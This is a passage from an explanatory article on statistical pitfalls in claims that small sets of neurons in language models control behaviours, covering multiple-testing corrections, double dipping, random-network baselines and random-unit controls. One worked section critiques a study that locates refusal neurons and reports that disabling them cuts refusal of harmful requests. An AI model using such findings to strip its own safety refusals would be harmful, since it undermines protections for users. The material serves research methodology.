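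If no neurons are related to a behaviour, the share expected to pass the test by chance equals the p-value threshold. A threshold of 0.001 would select about 0.1% of the neurons, or about 348, whatever the behaviour. A researcher could therefore report that 0.1% of a network's neurons are linked to hallucination even if none are.

### How strong the best chance finding looks

The top-ranked neurons in such a search can also show large correlations. Suppose that 100 prompts are each labelled by whether the model showed the behaviour, and that all 348,160 neurons are independent of the label and of each other. Each neuron's sample correlation r with the label will still differ from zero by chance. For a sample of n prompts, Fisher's transformation, atanh(r), gives a value that roughly follows a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3).

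The strongest of 348,160 noise neurons should lie near the point that one neuron in 348,160 passes by chance. That corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, or 4.68 standard deviations from zero. Transforming back gives

r ≈ tanh(4.68 / √97) ≈ 0.44

(The approximation is slightly off this far from zero. An exact calculation for normally distributed activations gives 0.45.)

Real neurons are correlated, so they offer fewer independent chances of a lucky match. This lowers the figure, but even if they offered only as many chances as 10,000 independent neurons, the best chance match would still reach about 0.38.

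The best correlation expected by chance depends far more on the number of prompts than on the number of neurons. A pool of neurons ten times larger raises it from 0.44 to only 0.48. Using 1,000 prompts instead of 100 cuts it to 0.15, and using 10,000 cuts it to 0.05. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore unremarkable with 100 prompts but very strong evidence against a chance finding with 1,000.

### Correcting for the number of tests

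Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier, because a brain scan divides the brain into tens of thousands of small cubes (voxels) and researchers test each one. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They ran a standard analysis with a threshold of p < 0.001 and a minimum cluster of three voxels. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant, including a cluster in the fish's brain cavity. On average, about eight voxels would reach p < 0.001 by chance alone. When they corrected for the number of tests, no voxel remained significant, even at much looser thresholds.

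One error rate researchers can control is the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it no higher than a chosen level α by requiring each p-value to be at most α/m, where m is the number of tests. For Gemma-3-4B and α = 0.05, the limit is 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, so with 100 prompts a neuron needs a correlation of about 0.5 to pass.

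A limit this strict can make a behaviour look more localized than it is. Suppose 100 of the neurons have a true correlation of 0.3 with the label. With 100 prompts, each has about a 1% chance of reaching the required correlation of 0.5, so about one will pass. With 1,000 prompts, the required correlation falls to 0.17, and nearly all of them will pass. The localization percentage rises a hundredfold, from 0.0003% to 0.03%, only because the dataset is larger.

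The false discovery rate is a more lenient target. It is the expected share of false positives among the units declared significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps this share at or below a chosen level q as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank k with the limit k · q/m.
3. Find the last rank at which the p-value is within its limit.
4. Declare that unit and every unit ranked above it significant.

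A p-value threshold of t lets through at most about m · t false positives. If k units pass in total, the false share is at most about m · t/k. Keeping this share to no more than q therefore limits t to k · q/m.

The table applies the procedure to ten invented p-values with q = 0.05. The Bonferroni limit is 0.005 for every row.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Passes p < 0.05 | Passes Bonferroni | Passes Benjamini–Hochberg |
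|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.025 | yes | no | yes |
| 6 | 0.048 | 0.030 | yes | no | no |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.035 | no | no | no |
| 8 | 0.380 | 0.040 | no | no | no |
| 9 | 0.620 | 0.045 | no | no | no |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.050 | no | no | no |

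The same data yield six, two or five significant units, depending on how significance is decided. The unit at rank 3 exceeds its own limit but still passes because units further down the list are within theirs.

A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over many hypothetical repetitions of a study. If a paper reports 400 neurons at that rate, about 20 would typically be false positives, but the actual number could be much higher or lower. The procedure also doesn't show which ones are false.

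Corrections took time to become routine in neuroscience. The full paper by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, which shares its title with their 2009 poster, surveyed five journals and found that between 60% and 75% of relevant articles from 2008 had used a correction. Many of the other researchers relied on a stricter threshold and a minimum cluster size. Bennett and colleagues object that researchers applied the same thresholds to 15,000 voxels as to 45,000, although the expected number of false positives is three times larger with 45,000. Interpretability researchers who use one fixed score threshold for models of different sizes have the same problem.

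### Correlation between units

Neurons in a network share inputs, so their activations are often correlated. The Bonferroni correction is still valid when they are, but it is stricter than necessary. If the 348,160 neurons consisted of 34,816 groups of ten identical copies, there would be only 34,816 distinct tests, and the corrected significance threshold would be ten times too low.

A permutation test avoids this waste. The researcher shuffles the labels among the prompts, recomputes every neuron's correlation with them and records the largest. This is repeated a thousand times, and the cutoff is the value that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed. Shuffling breaks any link between the neurons and the behaviour but preserves the correlations between neurons, so the cutoff takes those correlations into account. The activations stay the same, so the model does not have to run again.

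The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive correlation. Researchers can extend it to every form of correlation by dividing the target q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For 348,160 neurons that sum is 13.3, so a target of 5% becomes 0.4%, which greatly reduces sensitivity. Correlation also makes the number of false positives less predictable. If 500 noise neurons rise and fall together, they will usually all fail the test, but occasionally all 500 will pass.

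Neither correction separates units that carry information of their own from units that are merely correlated with them. A neuron that only copies another, like C in the earlier toy case, is still correlated with the behaviour, so it is a true positive in any test of correlation, and including it raises the percentage.

Knockoffs, a method from statistics, test for something narrower: whether a unit helps to predict the label once all the other units are known. For each unit, the researcher generates an artificial one called a knockoff. The knockoffs are correlated with each other and with the real units in the same way as the real units are, but the researcher generates them without looking at the labels. A classifier then receives both versions of every unit, and each unit gets the score

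W(j) = |weight of unit j| − |weight of its knockoff|

A unit that adds nothing is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of units at or below −t therefore estimates how many useless units lie at or above t. The researcher picks the smallest t for which

(1 + number of units with W ≤ −t) / (number of units with W ≥ t) ≤ q

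and selects the units with W at or above t. The method thus controls the false discovery rate without assuming that the units are independent.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to learned features from one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The task was to tell positive from negative film reviews, using 4,096 sentences. The layer has 32,768 features, but the method needs more samples than features to estimate their correlations, so Enkhbayar tested only the 512 with the highest average activation. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the procedure selected 129 features, or 25% of those tested and 0.4% of the layer's features.

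Choosing the 512 features by activation does not bias the result, because that choice ignored the labels. But it leaves 98% of the features untested, including rare ones that could be very informative. The guarantee also may not hold, because Enkhbayar generated knockoffs from a normal distribution, whereas a learned feature is typically zero on most inputs. A classifier might treat the two differently for that reason alone, and a useless feature would then no longer have an even chance of beating its knockoff.

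The procedure does not support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the remaining 75% represent noise or spurious correlations. It limits false positives among the selected features but does not limit how many useful features it misses. It can miss important features because they are correlated. If two features are exact copies, neither adds anything once the other is known, so the procedure treats both as useless.

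Scaling up is also hard. The correlation matrix for Gemma-3-4B's neurons would have 121 billion entries, and estimating it directly would take more than 348,160 prompts. In practice, researchers would have to filter or group the neurons first.

### Choosing and measuring with the same data

If a researcher selects units and measures their strength on the same data, the measured strength is inflated. Statisticians call this circular analysis, or double dipping. Correcting for multiple tests does not prevent it, because the correction only affects which units are selected.

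The effect can be very large for a group of units. In the earlier example of 348,160 independent noise neurons and 100 prompts, the top 0.1% (348 neurons) have an average correlation of about 0.35 with the label, ignoring signs. Standardising their activations, flipping the ones with negative correlations and adding them up gives a total that correlates with the labels at about 0.99, because each neuron matches the labels a little and their mismatches cancel out. On 100 new prompts, the expected correlation is zero.

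Circularity also affects summary statistics that look like independent checks. Enkhbayar reports that the selected features score 5.4 times as high as the typical rejected one, and calls this evidence of genuine separation because a ratio of 2 to 3 is usually considered meaningful. But this score, W, is also the one used to select the features. Even if the scores were normally distributed noise, selecting the top quarter would give a ratio of about 2. The classifier's reported accuracy of 77.4% is also inflated because it was measured on the training sentences.

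Selection also exaggerates real effects. In the Bonferroni example, neurons with a true correlation of 0.3 were selected only if their measured correlation reached 0.5, so any that were selected would appear at least two-thirds stronger than they are. The exaggeration is greatest with small samples and strict cutoffs, which often accompany very low percentages of selected units.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example with biological neurons. Researchers find that a treatment has no overall effect on firing rates, so they group the neurons by how active they were before treatment. The neurons that started low then seem to have become more active. But some of them were low only by chance on the first measurement and would have risen on the second without treatment. An interpretability researcher could make the same mistake by picking the neurons that respond least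 to a prompt set and then reporting that fine-tuning "activated" them.

#### The dispute in neuroscience

In 2009, two papers made circular analysis a major issue in brain imaging. In one of them, *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) examined studies that reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality measures. They argued that these correlations were too high given the noise in the measurements. The expected maximum correlation between two noisy measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, even a perfect underlying relationship would show up as a correlation of about 0.75.

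The other paper, by Kriegeskorte, Baker and colleagues, examined 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals had published in one year and found double dipping in 57 of them (42%), according to Begley in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer*. Their simulation, shown on the website of the MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, illustrates how double dipping distorts results. The simulated region responded equally to two conditions, A and B. The researchers located the region by looking for voxels that responded more to A than to another condition, D. In the same data, the difference between A and B was significant at p < 0.01, because the selection had favoured voxels whose noise happened to raise A. When they located the region with independent data, the false difference disappeared.

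The statisticians Nichols and Poline (2009), in a commentary on the paper by Vul and colleagues, called its argument overstated and objected that it cast suspicion on sound methods for testing whether an effect exists. Their point is valid for language models too. If a study corrects properly for multiple tests, circularity makes the reported strength of the selected units' effects unreliable, but it does not invalidate the finding that those effects exist. The strength matters a great deal when the claim is that a few units control a behaviour.

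#### Splitting the data

Researchers can avoid selection bias by choosing the units on one set of prompts and measuring their effect on another. Noise that inflated a unit's apparent effect in the first set does not carry over to the second, so the estimate for the selected units is unbiased. Arora and colleagues did this in their study of subject–verb agreement. Bennett and colleagues point out that splitting the data also permits a looser cutoff in the first half, because the second half provides an independent test.

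The separation between training and test data has to cover every choice that depends on the data. A researcher who uses all the prompts to pick neurons or tune a penalty strength or cutoff, and then cross-validates only the classifier, has already used the test prompts. Near-duplicates also leak information, so prompts made from one template, or rows taken from one response, belong on the same side of the split.

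Splitting the data in half removes the effect of chance but not any bias that both halves share. If all the harmful prompts in a dataset are long and all the harmless ones are short, neurons that respond to length will pass the test in both halves. Detecting this bias requires prompts from a different source.

### A worked example: safety neurons in vision-language models

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used several of these safeguards, and its details show how much still depends on how researchers apply them. The researchers searched ten models that accept both images and text, with between 2 and 32 billion parameters, for neurons that make the models refuse harmful requests. They concluded that an average of 88 per model, "less than 0.01% of the total, account for refusal". They counted the gate and value channels of a neuron separately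 and included entries of attention outputs, which gave a pool of roughly a million units.

The number of units shrank in stages:

| Stage | Units per model |
|---|---|
| Pool | about 1,000,000 |
| Passed the screening cutoff | 1,800–2,300 |
| Tested by patching in each round | 500 at most |
| Confirmed in round 1 | 34–76 |
| Confirmed after three rounds | 48–130 |

#### The screening cutoff

Li and colleagues scored each unit by how differently it behaved on harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. The score is the difference between the two average activations, divided by their pooled standard deviation, with its sign taken from a classifier. They then standardised the scores within each layer and selected as candidates the units more than 3 standard deviations from the layer's average.

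If the scores in a layer were normally distributed, 0.27% of units would pass this cutoff by chance. That is 2,700 out of a million, somewhat more than the 1,800 to 2,300 that passed. The paper also says the screening reduced the number of units about 400-fold, which implies a pool of 720,000 to 920,000, of which about 1,900 to 2,500 would pass by chance. On either estimate, the number of candidates is no higher than chance alone would produce.

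The candidates may still reflect a real signal. Standardising within a layer removes information about signal strength, because multiplying every score in the layer by ten leaves the standardised scores unchanged. A layer full of units that respond strongly to harmful requests could therefore have as few units pass the cutoff as a layer with no such units. The cutoff is a reasonable way to shorten the list for a more resource-intensive test, but the length of the list is not evidence of localization.

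The compute-intensive test covered only the 500 highest-ranked candidates, so most of the units that passed screening went untested. With three rounds, the procedure could confirm at most 1,500 units, or about 0.15% of a million. Because of this cap, it would have produced a small percentage even if the mechanism were widely distributed.

#### Whether 300 controls are enough

To test a candidate, the researchers replaced its activation with its average on harmless requests and measured how much the probability of a refusal fell, averaged over 250 harmful requests. They did the same for 300 control units from outside the candidate list and expressed each candidate's effect as

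Z = (effect of the candidate − average effect of the controls) / standard deviation of the control effects

Z was converted to a p-value using the normal distribution, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure was then applied at a false discovery rate of 5%. This is much better than accepting every unit with a non-zero effect, since changing almost any unit shifts the output slightly.

The weak point is the conversion to p-values. Unless we assume a normal distribution, the smallest p-value that B controls can support is 1/(B + 1), which occurs when the candidate beats all of them. With 300 controls, that minimum is 0.0033. The next table shows what Benjamini–Hochberg requires for 500 candidates.

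| Units that pass | p-value required | Z required under a normal distribution | Controls needed without that assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 3.72 | 9,999 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 3.29 | 1,999 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 3.09 | 999 |
| 34 | 0.0034 | 2.71 | 294 |
| 76 | 0.0076 | 2.43 | 131 |

With 300 controls and no assumption about the distribution, the procedure could confirm either no units or at least 34. The first-round counts, from 34 to 76, meet that minimum, but 19 of the 20 counts from rounds two and three are below it. Most of the later confirmations therefore probably depend on the assumption that the control effects are normally distributed far from their average. However, more units may have passed the statistical test than the paper counts, because Li and colleagues also required the effect to match the direction found in screening.

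The assumption of a normal distribution is doubtful because changing most units does almost nothing to refusal, while changing a few does a lot, which suggests longer tails. Under a double-exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, a unit with no special role would exceed a Z of 2.43 about twice as often as under a normal distribution, and a Z of 3.72 about 26 times as often. Testing 9,999 controls would settle the question but would take roughly 13 times as much computation per round.

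The choice of controls may also favour the candidates. The screening selected candidates whose activations differ sharply between harmful and harmless requests, and excluded such units from the controls. Replacing an activation with its harmless average will therefore tend to change a candidate more than a control. Part of a high Z could be due to this larger change, and controls matched on the size of the change would have removed that difference.

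#### Three rounds and two kinds of input

After each round, the researchers held the confirmed units at their average values on harmless inputs and searched again for backup units that take over when others are disabled. The first round found between 38% and 78% of each model's final total. In one model the three rounds found 64, 29 and 30 units, so a fourth might have found more. The total therefore depends partly on the decision to stop after three rounds.

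Li and colleagues controlled the false discovery rate at 5% separately in each of three rounds and then combined the results. The false share of the combined set can be no larger than the sum of the false shares in the three rounds, which guarantees only that its false discovery rate is at most 15%.

The researchers searched for units that drive refusal of harmful images and found between 0 and 9 per model, compared with 48 to 130 for text. They conclude that visual safety is spread more widely. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure exaggerates this contrast, because its Z threshold falls as more units pass. A Z of 2.5 is enough in a text search that confirms 76 units, but a single strong unit in an image search needs 3.72, so one with a Z of 3 would fail. Comparing the number of units above the same Z in both searches would be fairer. The researchers also offer evidence from directions in the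 models' internal activations, which does not depend on this count.

#### The share of units and the size of the effect

Disabling the text units lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests like those used in the search. This is a substantial effect for fewer than 0.01% of the units, but "account for refusal" is too strong, because a drop of 9 points leaves most refusals in place in a model that usually refuses.

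These drops may also be inflated. Li and colleagues computed the screening scores on a validation split and measured the drop on a held-out 20% of the requests. The paper describes only one 80/20 split, and if the two sets are the same, the same requests were used both to rank the units and to measure their effect. On 200 requests from a different dataset, the drop was smaller in all ten models, averaging 10 points instead of 19. Reusing requests would produce such a decline, but so would a change in the type of request.

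Another test combined 472 harmful requests with several kinds of image. The drop averaged 43 points but ranged from 8 points in a model with 100 selected units to 87 in a model with 48. The percentage of units selected hardly varies between models, but their effect varies tenfold, so the percentage is a poor guide to how much control the units have.

Testing on a separate source matters because a held-out split of the search dataset cannot show whether a unit's effect extends to images from elsewhere. In one model, disabling a single unit lowered refusals by 40 points on held-out images from the search dataset but did not lower them on the other image benchmark. Li and colleagues suggest that such units respond to surface features of the search images.

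### What a method finds in an untrained network

Even a perfect correction for multiple tests doesn't show whether training produced the pattern a method found. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing this by running the same analysis on a network with random weights. Its first example passes 300 film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and correlates summaries of each layer's activations with whether the review was positive. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05, but according to the paper they should no longer be significant after a correction for multiple tests.

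A classifier trained on the random network's activations predicted the sentiment of reviews better than chance, and multiple testing does not explain this result. A random network still turns each word into a consistent pattern of numbers, so words such as "wonderful" and "terrible" produce different activations, which the classifier can learn to use. The activations therefore contain real information about sentiment, but it comes from the text, not from anything the network has learned.

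The right comparison for a claim about learning is therefore the score that the same method reaches on random networks. With B such networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

When the paper applied this test to BERT, every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment well above chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random versions. The smallest p-value the test can produce depends on the number of random networks. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers requires a p-value of about 0.0042 or less, which takes at least 239 random networks.

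The same problem affects learned features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extracted features from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and from versions of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and the researchers scored how well the description identified the text that activated the feature. In many settings, random and trained models had similar scores. The gap was wider in small models than in the largest one. Scores fell to about chance when the researchers replaced each word's representation with fresh noise at each occurrence, so the scoring method does detect a complete lack of structure.

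Features in the random models mostly responded to one or a few words, while those in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues take this as a sign that trained models contain more abstract features, a difference the standard scores don't measure. A high share of "interpretable" features is therefore weak evidence that a method has found something the model learned.

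For localization claims, comparison with a random-weights model works best when the claim is about prediction. Researchers could pass the 2,000 responses from the H-Neurons study through a copy of the model with random weights and fit the same classifier to its activations. If the classifier detected false answers as well as before, using as few neurons, the original neurons would probably be picking up the wording of the answers. The comparison is less useful for claims about control, because a random network does not answer questions or refuse requests, so disabling its neurons cannot remove those behaviours. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists less drastic alternatives, such as randomising only one block of layers or using a partly trained version of the model. These networks may still show some of the behaviour.

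## Comparison with random units and what passing it shows

A random-unit control applies the same intervention to an equal number of randomly drawn units or, for a circuit, to a random subgraph of the same size. It tests whether the selected units matter more than others in the same network. If intervening on the selected units has a much larger effect than intervening on random ones, the effect is not simply the result of disturbing that many units. Comparisons with random networks instead test whether training produced a pattern.

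### What each comparison tests

Each comparison tests its own null hypothesis about the selected set K. Rejecting that hypothesis rules out one explanation for K's effect but leaves others open.

| Units used for comparison | Null hypothesis | What could still explain K's larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn uniformly from the pool | K has no more effect than a typical set of its size | K's units matter for everything the model does |
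| Drawn from the same layers and component types | K has no more effect than other units in the same places | K's units are more active or have larger weights |
| Matched on activation size | K has no more effect than equally active units | K's units matter for many behaviours |
| Highly correlated with K's units | K has no more effect than units with a similar signal | K's units matter for many behaviours |
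| Taken from the bottom of the ranking | The ranking has no relation to the size of the effect | The bottom units are nearly inactive |
| Selected for another behaviour | K has no more effect on this behaviour than units chosen for a different one | K's units also matter for behaviours nobody tested |

To match on activation size, a researcher can sort the pool into bins by average activation and draw as many unselected units from each bin as K has in that bin. This fails if K contains the most active units in the network, because no unselected unit is similarly active. To match on correlation, the researcher picks, for each unit in K, an unselected unit whose activation rises and falls with that unit's activation.

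If K ties with correlated units, those units can have the same effect as K. This undermines a claim that K is unique, but not a claim that K influences the model's behaviour.

### Why uniform draws are easy to beat

Switching off a typical unit in a large network barely changes the output. Suppose that 1% of a model's neurons noticeably affect its output, whatever the task. A uniform random sample of 100 neurons will contain about one of them. A selection procedure that favours influential neurons, but uses no information about the behaviour under study, could pick 100 of them. Switching those off would affect the behaviour much more than switching off the random sample, even if they had no special connection to it.

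*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this gap can be. The study looked for neurons that are among the most active on each of four very different prompts: a general-knowledge question, a maths problem, a coding task and a word problem in Chinese. It also counted the channels of attention layers as neurons, giving a pool of 1,245,184 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Setting 90 of these to zero reduced the model's score to 0 on all four benchmarks. Guessing would score about 25% on one of them, the multiple-choice test MMLU, so the model must have stopped giving usable answers.

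Random neurons had far less effect. Switching off about 1,400 of them (0.1%) lowered the MMLU score by less than one percentage point. Switching off 1% lowered it from 71.3% to 49.7%, and it took 10% to bring all four scores to zero. A random-unit control is therefore much easier to beat with a small selected set than with a large one.

Ji and colleagues also tested neurons with unusually large weights. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where they switched off 1,077 neurons (0.08% of the pool) each time. "Keystone" is their name for the neurons they selected.

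| Neurons switched off | General knowledge | Maths | Maths in several languages | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 74.8% | 87.0% | 63.2% |
| Random | 74.5% | 68.8% | 84.0% | 62.7% |
| Large weights | 45.2% | 10.8% | 32.4% | 20.0% |
| Keystone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose a researcher looking for "maths neurons" had picked the large-weight ones, which are 0.08% of the model's neurons. Switching them off lowers accuracy by 64 points in maths, 43 in code and 30 in general knowledge, so much of the maths drop is general damage. Switching off random neurons lowers maths accuracy by 6 points, so the researcher could still truthfully report that the large-weight neurons have ten times the effect of random ones on maths.

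The effect of random units also depends on where they are in the model. When Ji and colleagues drew random neurons from one type of component at a time in the same model, those in the attention layers' key projections lowered maths accuracy to 62.8%, while those in the feed-forward layers' input projections did not lower it. If a selected set consists mostly of attention channels, a control made mostly of feed-forward neurons will understate the effect of random attention channels.

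Comparing K with units selected for another behaviour is a good way to detect general damage. Han and colleagues did this for each reasoning domain they studied. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, replacing the activations of language neurons lowered accuracy by 19.6 points on language tasks and by 0.4 points on other tasks. Replacing the activations of neurons from other domains lowered accuracy on language tasks by 0.4 points. Because the same procedure selected both sets, its tendency to select influential neurons cannot explain the difference. In every domain, neurons from the same domain also had the larger effect when the researchers used zero or mean ablation instead.

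### Why five random sets cannot reach p = 0.05

A p-value can be calculated from random sets of units in the same way as from random networks. If b of R random sets have at least as large an effect as the selected set, the p-value is (b + 1)/(R + 1), so it cannot be below 1/(R + 1). That minimum is the probability that the selected set would have the largest effect if all R + 1 sets were interchangeable. With five random sets, the minimum is 1/6, or about 0.17, even if the selected set has a hundred times the effect of any of them. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 random sets, and 0.01 requires at least 99.

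The formula comes from permutation tests, and here the test shuffles which units are labelled "selected". *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) sets out the conditions under which the formula is exact, including that the random arrangements all differ from one another and from the original. When a researcher draws hundreds of neurons from hundreds of thousands, repeats are so unlikely that this requirement hardly matters.

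A common mistake is to use b/R instead, which gives a p-value of zero whenever the selected set comes first. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, warned that this is especially harmful when a study runs many tests. If a study runs 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes will have a p-value of zero by chance. Since zero is below any threshold, no correction for multiple tests will remove them.

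A researcher can get a smaller p-value from five random sets by assuming that their effects are normally distributed. Suppose the random sets lower accuracy by 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4 points, and the selected set lowers it by 3.0. A t-test that treats the selected set as one new draw gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.002, compared with 0.17 from ranking the sets. The smaller value depends on the assumption of normality, which five draws are too few to check.

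The distribution of damage across random sets probably has a long tail, as it does for single units. A random draw of 1,000 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has only about a 7% chance of including any of the 90 keystone neurons, so five such draws will miss them all about 70% of the time. If including even one did serious damage, five draws would usually greatly understate how much random sets vary.

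Testing several networks also adds evidence that the selection procedure generally works. If the procedure were no better than random selection, the selected set would beat all five random sets in each of three independently trained models with probability (1/6)³, or about 0.005. Beating the random sets in all three models is weaker evidence about the selected set in any one model.

But averages over networks can hide large differences. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 67 grammatical patterns, such as agreement between subject and verb. For each pattern, it selected the 1% of residual-stream entries that differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Setting these entries to zero lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61%, compared with 1.68% for four random sets. The drop ranged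 from 0.76% in one model to 20.91% in another, and two of the seven models accounted for 63% of the total drop. In the least affected model, the drop was smaller than the average for random entries across all seven models.

### Why many prompts do not make up for one random set

The effect of switching off a set of units varies from prompt to prompt, and the average effect varies from one random set to another. A t-test over prompts accounts only for the variation between prompts. If a study compares the selected set with only one random set, the test can give a tiny p-value even when many other random sets would have as large an effect as the selected one.

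Suppose the average effects of random sets have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The average effects of two such sets will typically differ by about 1.4 points (1 × √2). Suppose also that the difference between the two sets varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 5 points. A paired t-test over N prompts uses a standard error of 5/√N for the average difference. With 1,000 prompts this is 0.16 points, so any difference above 0.31 points is significant at the 0.05 level, and two random sets usually differ by more than that.

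| Prompts | Smallest significant difference | Chance that two random sets differ "significantly" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 points | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.31 points | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 points | 94% |

Adding prompts makes the problem worse. The test correctly detects that these two sets have different average effects, but so do almost any two sets. To find out whether the selected set is unusual, a researcher should average each set's effect over the prompts and compare the selected set's average with those of many random sets.

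*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses paired t-tests of this kind, over 100 examples, to compare targeted ablation with matched random controls. Such a test can show that the measured difference is larger than the noise between examples. Chen and colleagues reported p-values as low as 10⁻¹⁸ for safety neurons. These cannot come from ranking random sets either, because that would take 10¹⁸ draws.

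### Grammar neurons in Llama 3

*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler, 2025) reports one of the largest gaps between selected and random neurons. The researchers gave Llama 3 (8B) the beginnings of sentences and looked for neurons associated with the next word being a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. In each layer, they kept the 5% of neurons that contributed most to each prediction, then the 100 that appeared most often for each part of speech. They then used a chi-squared test to remove neurons that appeared about equally often for all four, after accounting for how common each part of speech was in the data. This left 5,228 of 458,752 neurons, or 1.1%.

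The researchers disabled these neurons and measured how often the next word changed to a different part of speech. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer.

| Original part of speech | Changed after disabling selected neurons | Changed after disabling random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
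| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |
| Average | 41.2% | 3.6% |

With 200 test samples per category, chance variation between prompts cannot explain such large gaps. Matching by layer also rules out the possibility that the selected neurons merely sit in more sensitive layers. The paper does not state how many random sets it used, so the table does not show how much the random figures vary between draws.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the effect is specific to grammar. The procedure starts by keeping neurons that strongly influence the next word, whatever its part of speech, and most random neurons have little influence on it. The outcome measure also counts any change in part of speech as an effect on grammar, so a model too damaged to produce anything but commas would score 100%.

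Of the 6,623 neurons that reached the paper's chi-squared test, the 1,395 that failed it would be a better control. They were also influential, but had no clear association with a part of speech. If disabling the same number of selected neurons changed the part of speech much more often than disabling these, general influence would be a less plausible explanation.

The choice of prompts also helps explain the low figures for random neurons. The researchers kept only sentence beginnings for which the original text and all ten completions by another language model continued with the same part of speech. Such contexts strongly favour one part of speech, so a small disturbance is unlikely to make the model produce a different one.

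### Random units in bilingual models

Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, found that the effect of zeroing random units in bilingual models also depends on the type of unit and the prompt. They trained small GPT-2 models on English and one of 15 other languages, then selected the 5% of units in each type of component that responded most strongly to grammatical English sentences compared with ungrammatical ones. They set these units to zero, measured how often the model still preferred the grammatical sentence, and repeated the test with five random sets of units.

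When the researchers switched off the selected attention and feed-forward units together, accuracy fell by about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random units. When they instead selected entries in the output of whole layers, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues had done, accuracy also fell, but switching off random entries lowered it by about as much. Without the random comparison, this second drop would have looked like evidence of grammar units.

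The results changed when Issam and colleagues preceded the test sentences with a translation of the grammatical sentence in the model's other language. Switching off the selected entries in the layer outputs then lowered accuracy by nearly 5%, and switching off random entries also lowered it more than before. The researchers attribute this to self-repair, in which other units take over when some are switched off. With the translation present, most of the grammar units were in the last few layers, leaving few later layers to compensate.

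If this explanation is right, selected units in the last layers should be compared with random units from those same layers. Random units drawn uniformly from the whole network would include many whose loss later layers can compensate for, so the selected units would look more special than they are.

With five random sets, a test on a single model can't reach p = 0.05 without assumptions about the distribution. But the study covers 15 languages, each with its own models. If the selected units beat all five random sets in most of those models, the combined evidence would be strong. The averages over languages don't show how often this happened.

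The researchers also compared two groups of grammar units: those active both with and without the translation, and those active only with it. When the translation was present, switching off units from the first group lowered accuracy more than twice as much as switching off an equal number from the second. The same procedure selected both groups, so its general tendency to select influential units cannot easily explain the difference.

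### When a reversed ranking does better

In a good ranking, the units at the top should matter more than those at the bottom. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found that rankings can fail this check. They studied a multilingual version of BERT, counting 768 neurons per layer as Durrani and colleagues did, and ranked the neurons by how closely they related to properties such as tense, number or gender. They compared three ranking methods, the reverse of each, and a random order.

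The first test measured how well classifiers could predict a property from the top-ranked neurons. In about half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer, one type of classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than another type did with its own best ranking. Accuracy therefore depended heavily on the classifier, so it was an unreliable measure of the ranking's quality.

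Next, they set neurons to zero and checked whether the model's word predictions changed. In most cases, they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 without changing the output, whichever ranking they used. When they zeroed more, the reversed ranking sometimes gave better results than the original. When they zeroed 80% to 90% of the neurons, the model mostly predicted meaningless punctuation.

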